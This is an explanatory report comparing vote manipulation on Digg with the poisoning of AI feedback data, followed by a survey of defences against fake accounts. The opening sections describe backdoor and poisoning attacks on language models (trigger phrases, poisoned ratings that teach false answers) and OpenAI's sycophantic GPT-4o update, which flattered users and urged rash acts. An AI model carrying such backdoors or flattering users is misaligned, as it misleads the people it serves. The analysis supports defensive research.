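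The researchers also did not attack a commercial system. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43 percent of attempts when they asked it to choose at random, so an attacker could obtain false answers to reward. But they could not test whether OpenAI would use such ratings or whether its training would respond to them in the same way. In their own experiments, they trained on every poisoned rating and did not try to remove any.

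### Why the number mattered more than the share

Poisoned ratings could influence a model even on a large service, where honest ratings would greatly outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues found that adding ordinary ratings protected the model surprisingly little in the multiple-choice tests. When they mixed 100 poisoned ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73 percent of the time.

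They think this is because the poisoned ratings push the model towards the same claim, while most honest ratings are unrelated to it. Ten thousand ratings of recipes and holiday plans do not correct a false report about share prices. On a leaderboard, by contrast, honest votes on a model directly offset false ones, which is why Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grew with the total number of votes.

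This explanation also suggests that popular subjects may be better protected than obscure ones, where the attacker could be the only person giving feedback. If thousands of users asked about share prices and gave the false report a thumbs down, their ratings would work against the poisoned ones. The experiment did not test this, because its ordinary ratings came from a general dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with poisoned text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor, a behaviour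 that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger. Here, that behaviour was producing gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text. The clean text probably did little to weaken the attack because it didn't train the models to produce anything else after the trigger.

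Souly and colleagues found much the same in later training, when they taught models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They saw this in both an open model from Meta and a commercial one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained their own copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo through a service for OpenAI's customers, so the test did not affect the version that everyone else used.

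These results make filtering pages by votes look more dangerous than it did in 2019. To get 250 pages past a threshold of three upvotes, an attacker would need 750 votes, which would cost about $15 at Novaknown's price. The attacker would also have to write the pages and get them past the developer's other filters, and a classifier for good writing would probably reject gibberish. A subtler attack might pass those filters, but Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and do not know whether complex ones would need more documents.

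How long a backdoor would last is also uncertain. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into a commercial assistant. Neither their study nor that of Hillel and colleagues demonstrates a complete attack on a finished product, but both show that a large amount of honest data is not enough protection by itself.

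### When honest ratings misled ChatGPT

In April 2025, feedback from ordinary users seems to have helped make ChatGPT worse without any attempt at manipulation. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

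OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small change in the weights can reverse which answer wins. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer wins 5.8 to 5.0. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer wins 6.0 to 5.6, and training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI has not published its weights, so this example shows only how a reversal could happen.

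OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard tests, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. It judged their reaction partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the training had rewarded the wrong thing.

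By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and could block a launch because of a model's behaviour, even if users' reactions looked good.

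The ratings may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. Still, the episode is better evidence of harm than the poisoning experiments in one respect, because it happened in a product people were using.

### Filtering ratings before training

A developer can discard suspicious ratings before they affect anything. The simplest filters remove careless ones. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a set of 6,858 votes from Arena's website-building contest, collected to test how well AI judges predict people's choices. The researchers removed ties and pairs of nearly identical websites, and kept a vote only if the person had spent between one and ten minutes using the sites. A similar time limit would have excluded many of the rapid diggs that Zhu found,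 but an AI agent can easily wait a minute before voting.

Developers could also leave conversations out of their training data based on what the user asks the model to do. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, the user has to make the model choose between statements at random, which few people do for ordinary reasons. The researchers varied their wording, though, so a filter based only on particular phrases would probably miss some of these conversations.

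A developer could also check highly rated answers against reliable sources. This should catch a false report about share prices, but not a claim the sources don't cover. The developer could also discard useful ratings by mistake, because when a model's information is out of date, users who reward the correct new answer look much like attackers who reward a false one.

Developers may also catch a problem by testing the finished model, if they know what to look for. OpenAI now knows to test for sycophancy. But a tester who didn't know the trigger phrase would be unlikely to find a backdoor like those in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

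Outsiders know little about which of these filters companies use. OpenAI explained in some detail how it combines reward signals, but its account of the GPT-4o update does not describe any screening of ratings for manipulation, and OpenAI had little reason to discuss it because manipulation was not the problem. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not assess, and say they contacted major AI companies about the attack. Companies have good reason to keep the details private, because an attacker who knew the rules could work around them. Digg kept its formula secret for the same reason, but its users could at least compare the diggs with the front page.

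### What carries over

As on Digg, the people who give the most feedback on a subject can have influence far out of proportion to their number. A few dozen early voters could decide what Digg's readers saw, and a few hundred ratings might shift a model's answers on a subject that few other people rate. A manipulator may not need AI agents, because one person could give 200 ratings in an afternoon. Agents would matter more if a developer limited how many ratings it accepted from each account, or if the attack needed thousands of ratings, as it seems to for open-ended questions about facts.

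Digg had to rank stories within hours, while they were still news, but an AI developer can hold ratings back for weeks, filter them and test their effect before releasing a model. It can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did within days when its model began flattering users. This works only if the developer notices the problem, and the flattery was easy to notice because it affected conversations on every subject.

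Bad results are harder for outsiders to find in a model than they were on Digg, because ratings of a chatbot's answers are private and only the company could investigate them as critics investigated the top users' diggs in 2006. Newer stories also replaced a bad one on Digg within a few days at most, whereas a falsehood that a model has learned can remain until later training happens to weaken it or someone discovers it. A developer that has published its model for download can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

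## Limiting how much a group of accounts can count

A site can try to keep fake accounts out, or it can let them in and give their votes less weight. Digg tried both: in 2006 it gave friends' votes less weight, which probably helped a little, and in 2026 the rebuilt site banned accounts, which did not save it. Researchers and other companies have gone further, but every defence they have found also disadvantages honest users in some way.

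### Why free accounts are hard to police

If accounts are free, one person can open enough of them to outvote everyone else. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that testing new accounts or asking existing users to vouch for them doesn't reliably prevent this without a central authority that knows who each user is.

Suppose opening an account requires solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute. Someone with 1,000 times as much computing power can open 1,000 accounts in that minute. Someone with a single laptop can open them one after another in about 17 hours, unless the site tests every account at the same time. Requiring three existing accounts to vouch for each newcomer is no safer, because anyone who controls three accounts can admit as many more as they like.

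Douceur wrote about computer networks with no central operator, whereas a company like Digg can set rules for all its users. But a company that doesn't know who its users are has to rely on someone else for that knowledge. A site that sends a code to a new user's phone, for example, depends on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warned that designers often depend on such outside authorities without thinking about it, and that a change to the outside system can remove the protection.

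Sellers use banks of SIM cards, known as SIM farms, to pass phone checks for many accounts. One card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, according to the University of Cambridge, which helps explain why a verification costs so little. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms.

Douceur's paper begins with a claim that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Limited time and energy gave some protection when a human had to run every persona, but AI agents can now supply both.

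Vouching is worth little when identities are easy to create, as agents' ratings of one another show. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback on agents registered on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. On one of them, BSC, the researchers flagged 96.3 percent of the feedback as coming from Sybil accounts. On another, Base, they flagged 92.6 percent of the ratings that came with a claimed proof of payment (713 of 770), the same rate as for ratings with no evidence that the two sides had ever dealt with each other. A flagged account is not necessarily fake, but a claimed payment evidently did not make a rating more believable.

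### Counting votes through friends

Fake accounts can befriend one another freely, but they can befriend a real person only if that person agrees. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system built around this difference. SumUp counts a vote only if it can trace a path of friendships from a trusted user, called the collector, to the voter. Each friendship can carry only a limited number of votes.

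Suppose the collector has two friends, each of whom has two more, and the site expects about six honest votes.

1. The collector starts with six tickets and gives three to each friend.
2. Each friend keeps one ticket and passes on the other two, one to each of their own friends. Those four people keep theirs, so the tickets run out.
3. The tickets determine how many votes each link can carry. The collector's own links can carry three each, so SumUp can count six votes in total. The next four links can carry two each, one for the ticket and one that every link gets anyway. Links further out can carry only one.
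4. SumUp looks for a path to each voter. A counted vote uses up one place on every link along its path. If all the paths to a voter are full, that person's vote does not count.

In a much larger network, a spammer might open 1,000 accounts far from the collector, with only three links from honest users to any of them. All 1,000 votes would have to pass through those three links, which can carry one vote each. If 30 honest users and all the fake accounts digg a story, SumUp counts at most 33 diggs, too few to reach the May 2006 threshold of about 43.

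A site can't know in advance how many honest votes a story will get, so SumUp starts with 100 tickets and doubles that number whenever the votes it counts exceed half the tickets.

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on friend networks from YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial one, adding 100 links from honest users to fake accounts. On average, SumUp counted about one bogus vote per link, even when a tenth of the honest users voted. When fewer than 1 percent of honest users voted, which is realistic for a large site, it also counted more than 90 percent of their votes. An earlier system, SybilLimit, accepted about 30 fake voters per link.

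SumUp's protection is much weaker if the attacker gets close to the collector. In one test, one of the collector's four links led to the attacker, who could cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. After the collector reported the votes as false, SumUp cut the attacker's capacity to 97, and after twelve rounds it had removed 90 percent of the attacker's links. This correction depends on the collector recognising false votes, which is much easier when the votes are for a corrupted file than when they are diggs for a dull story.

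### SumUp's audit of Digg

Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on Digg's records from December 2004 to September 2008, with Kevin Rose as the collector. They looked at the diggs that 137,480 stories had received before promotion, and called a story suspicious if SumUp could count only a small share of them. They checked random samples of 30 suspicious stories by hand, using four cut-offs for that share.

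| Share of diggs counted | Suspicious stories | Advertising, phishing or obscure politics | Many new accounts | Fewer than 50 diggs in total | No obvious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 41 | 8 of 30 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Under 30% | 131 | 6 of 30 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Under 40% | 300 | 2 of 30 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Under 50% | 800 | 1 of 30 | 10 | 4 | 15 |

They concluded that at least half of the suspicious stories showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack, but for many of these stories the evidence was weaker than that. The most common sign was that more than 30 percent of the voters had registered on the day the story was submitted. SumUp can't count votes from accounts that nobody has befriended, and new accounts rarely have friends, so stories with many new voters were bound to look suspicious. A website could also have sent its readers to vote, as with the similar stories Zhu found.

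The best evidence comes from five stories on which one voter was linked to about 30 other accounts that had voted for the same story. Those accounts had similar names and were all created on the day the story was submitted, which is hard to explain innocently.

Buries provide a separate check. Among 5,794 stories promoted in August and September 2008, those with a smaller share of countable diggs received more buries after promotion. This suggests readers liked those stories less, though a weak story can reach the front page without fake accounts.

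Even the 800 suspicious stories were only about 0.6 percent of those promoted. Either Sybil attacks rarely succeeded on Digg, or the attackers used accounts that SumUp would have accepted because they had real friends.

SumUp would have had a serious drawback for Digg, because it would have ignored most votes from people outside the well-connected core of the network. Only about 466,000 of the 3 million accounts in the data belonged to this core, and most of the others had no fans at all. People outside the core cast about 12 percent of all diggs. Many of them were probably casual readers, whose opinions Digg needed if it wanted to predict what the whole audience would like.

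AI agents would weaken SumUp's main assumption, that it is hard for fake accounts to gain real friends. The Digg Patriots gained hundreds of real friends by digging other people's stories. An agent could do the same for months and also post good links. If each of 1,000 agents gained one real friend, SumUp could count all 1,000 votes. A site could recognise only friendships between people who have met in person, but that would exclude many more honest users.

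### One account for each person

Another approach is to check that every account belongs to a different person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a tax office, gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym on every site, and the sites and the issuer can't link these pseudonyms even if they work together.

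If Ann used such a credential to join Digg, the site would learn that she was a person with no other account there, but not her name. The tax office would not learn that she had joined. If Digg banned her, she could not come back with a new account.

Adler and colleagues relied on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. The issuer therefore needs some offline step, such as an appointment or a physical document. The cryptographic protection depends on the method the issuer chose, and the issuer would have to replace any method that someone broke.

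Even a well-designed credential could exclude honest people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. People may hesitate to speak freely if they fear that a site can identify them, even when it can't. Readers may dismiss posts from people who refuse to get a credential. A person banned by mistake could not simply open a new account, as many people can on today's sites.

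The largest scheme is Sam Altman's World ID, which scans a person's iris and stores a code derived from it. It is growing quickly. The World Foundation raised $52 million in a token sale to expand World ID's use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October, World launched tools for banks that also verify AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Businesses evidently want such checks, but their demand does not show that the checks would prevent vote manipulation.

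The best evidence on that comes from Idena, a blockchain that promised each verified person one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers its history from August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all users had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles that the AI of the time could not solve. Because everyone was tested at once, as Douceur's argument requires, hardly anyone could keep more than one account going. Idena also discouraged account sales by locking away a fifth of each account's earnings, which the seller could still withdraw after a sale, destroying the account.

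The tests kept bots out, but some users got around the rule of one person, one vote. They paid other people to solve the puzzles and hand over the secret keys that controlled their accounts. An account earned about $2 to $14 per round for half an hour's work, which was enough to attract people in Russia and Indonesia. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40 percent of the accounts.

Two of the largest operators confirmed that they paid participants. For the others, Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred payment from how their groups grew and from the absence of contracts or complaints. Two of the three authors held Idena's currency and one had founded the project, but that gave them little reason to exaggerate the project's failure.

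Idena paid people to be verified. A news site would not do that, but a vote buyer could. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite allegations that a World ID once sold for $30. At that price, fifty would cost $1,500, compared with $13 for fifty phone verifications at the average US price. Personhood checks could therefore make manipulation too expensive for small manipulators, but a large company could still afford to pay verified people.

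A real person can also let an agent use their account after passing the check. Adler and colleagues suggest allowing this openly by tying each agent to its owner's credential. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends much the same, so that others can see when several agents belong to one person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that proof of personhood does not transfer to agents, because an agent has no body to check and its owner can easily copy it. This is a serious problem if each agent gets a vote, but a news site could avoid it by giving each owner one vote, however many agents they run.

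This would still leave the problem of honest assistants that run on the same model, because their votes would all pass the check.

### Judging accounts by their behaviour

Most sites watch for signs of automation and act on suspicious accounts rather than asking everyone for proof of personhood at sign-up. Reddit began combining the two approaches in March 2026, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Accounts that look automated have to pass a check, such as a face scan on the user's own phone, and Reddit may restrict those that fail. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) lists unusually fast posting as one of the signs.

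Reddit wants to do this without learning who its users are. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, it prefers outside services that don't tell Reddit who a person is or learn the person's Reddit username. But a face scan that stays on a phone shows only that someone is present, not that they have no other accounts, so someone with fifty accounts could in principle unlock them all. World ID, which Reddit is considering, is meant to prevent this.

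Asking for a check is kinder than banning an account outright, because even a good detector makes many mistakes when most users are honest. Suppose a site has a million honest accounts and 10,000 fake ones, and its detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but flags 1 percent of the honest users. It will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 10,000 honest ones. If the site asks for a check instead of banning them, the honest users lose a minute or so rather than their accounts, provided that they have a suitable device and are willing to use it.

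The evidence that such detection works against AI-run accounts is weak. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers uncovered a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI to hold conversations. But a network that escaped detection would not appear in any study, and the bot numbers that Reddit and Digg have published also leave out the bots they missed. Adler and colleagues had already listed behavioural filters among the methods that often fail against capable AI.

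An agent can easily avoid some of the signs by waiting between votes and stopping for eight hours a night. Account age is no better a sign, because 1,000 accounts age as fast as one. If a site ignored votes from accounts less than a month old, a manipulator could open them all in January and use them in February. The rule would stop careless attackers like those who created their accounts on the day of the story, but it would also ignore every honest newcomer's votes for a month.

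Behavioural checks still have some value, because an agent that has to vote at a human pace needs many more accounts to cast the same number of votes, and each account costs money. But the checks do not help much if the manipulator already has enough accounts and each looks ordinary by itself. The site then has to compare the accounts with one another.

### Discounting votes that go together

A site can give a group of accounts less weight if its members usually vote alike. Digg's 2006 discount did this for friends. The site doesn't have to decide whether the accounts are fake, because a hundred accounts that always vote alike provide little more information than one.

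Idena shows how powerful this can be. Many of its users had openly assigned their accounts to a pool, and when users voted on changes to Idena's rules, each pool had only one vote. As a result, independent accounts had about 89 percent of the voting power, though they made up only about 27 percent of all accounts. They used it to change the rules in ways that made controlling other people's accounts less profitable. But the discount worked only because the pools were visible. An operator could have taken accounts out of a pool to regain their votes, and a voting ring on a news site would never register as a pool.

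Without such a register, the site has to infer groups from votes, and honest minorities can look just like rings. Imagine that 40 Welsh speakers use a mostly English-language news site. They digg nearly all the Welsh stories, which few other users can read. Suppose the average correlation between their votes is 0.3, compared with 0.01 among 60 other users. By the formula for effective votes, the Welsh speakers would count as about 3 voters and the others as about 38. The Welsh speakers are 40 percent of these 100 people but would have less than 8 percent of the influence.

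Limiting a group's votes makes sense if early votes are a sample for predicting what all readers will like, as Rose saw them. But if the site wants to give each person an equal say, the limit is unfair because group members lose most of their say for agreeing with one another.

Users of X can write short corrections to posts, called Community Notes, and rate one another's. X generally shows a note only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings both find it helpful. A news site could likewise promote a story only if enough liberals and enough conservatives dugg it. A thousand assistants running on one model would then have little effect by themselves, because the site would probably put them all in the same political group.

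This rule has drawbacks too. Conservatives could block an accurate story that embarrasses a conservative politician, however many liberals digg it. Each side would therefore have a power much like Digg's bury button. The Welsh speakers' stories would also fail, because neither side could read them.

A manipulator could also create accounts on both sides. The Digg Patriots dugg thousands of stories they disliked in return for votes, so a voting history can misrepresent what someone believes. An agent could build a false voting history with much less effort.

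A site that can't tell which accounts belong together could make change harder for everyone. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, studied rules that add imaginary votes for leaving things as they are. In one example, two fake voters want a change and three honest voters do not, but only one of the honest voters votes. The change wins two to one. With two imaginary votes against it, it loses three to two. They proved that no rule can better balance blocking fake voters with letting honest ones make changes, if any of the honest voters might not vote.

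On Digg, the status quo would be a story staying in the queue, so the imaginary votes would amount to a higher threshold for reaching the front page. To guard against 50 fake accounts, Digg could have raised its May 2006 threshold from 43 to 93 diggs, so that a spammer using them would still have needed 43 honest votes. But in Lerman's model, a story from a user without fans could not get more than about 43 diggs, however good it was. The higher threshold would therefore have blocked the spammer, but it would also have kept all stories from users without fans off the front page.

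### When the voters are real

Even if a site stops one person from voting many times, it may be unable to stop many people from voting together. The table shows how each defence would probably have worked against three kinds of manipulation. These judgements are based on how the defences work, not on tests.

| Defence | One person with 1,000 accounts | The Digg Patriots | Subvert and Profit's paid voters |
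|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes through friends | Strong, if few real users befriend the accounts | Weak, because members had many real friends | Weak, except against voters without friends |
| One account per person | Strong, unless the person rents identities | Removes only their extra accounts | Removes only their extra accounts |
| Checking behaviour | Catches careless attackers | Weak, because members behaved like other power users | Weak, because voters also dugg random stories |
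| Discounting similar votes | Strong, if the accounts vote alike | Moderate, because members often supported the same stories | Weak, because the service chose voters with little in common |
| Requiring agreement across groups | Strong, unless the accounts pose as both sides | Moderate, because members could hide their politics | Weak, because voters could come from both sides |

The first two defences target Sybil attacks and do little about collusion. Even a perfect system of personhood credentials would have left the Patriots' 54 known members with 54 votes and 54 buries.

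Discounting votes from a coordinated group would have worked better against buries than against diggs. Digg presumably knew who had buried each story. Members often dugg stories to repay favours, but they had no such reason to bury stories they liked. A group that kept burying the same stories within minutes would have stood out. Digg could have counted the group's buries as one or two without taking the bury button away from everyone else.

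Paid strangers are the hardest to stop, because they are real people who have little in common except the stories someone paid them to digg. Digg's staff might have done better to buy votes for a test story that nobody else would want to digg, much as Newitz did, and note which accounts voted for it. This would also work against rented AI agents, as long as the seller used the same accounts for other customers.

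### What carries over

Digg could use its friend lists to trace votes through real relationships. A model leaderboard has no such network, so its operators have to rely more on identity checks and on comparing people's votes. They choose which models each person sees, so they can show the same pair of answers to many people and check whether a group of accounts votes differently from everyone else.

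Limiting each person to one account would have achieved more on Digg than it would in preference training. A Digg user could digg a story only once, but a chatbot user can rate hundreds of answers on the same subject. A chatbot developer would also have to limit how many of one person's ratings count on each subject. That limit would reduce the influence of attackers, but also of honest experts who rate many answers in a narrow field.
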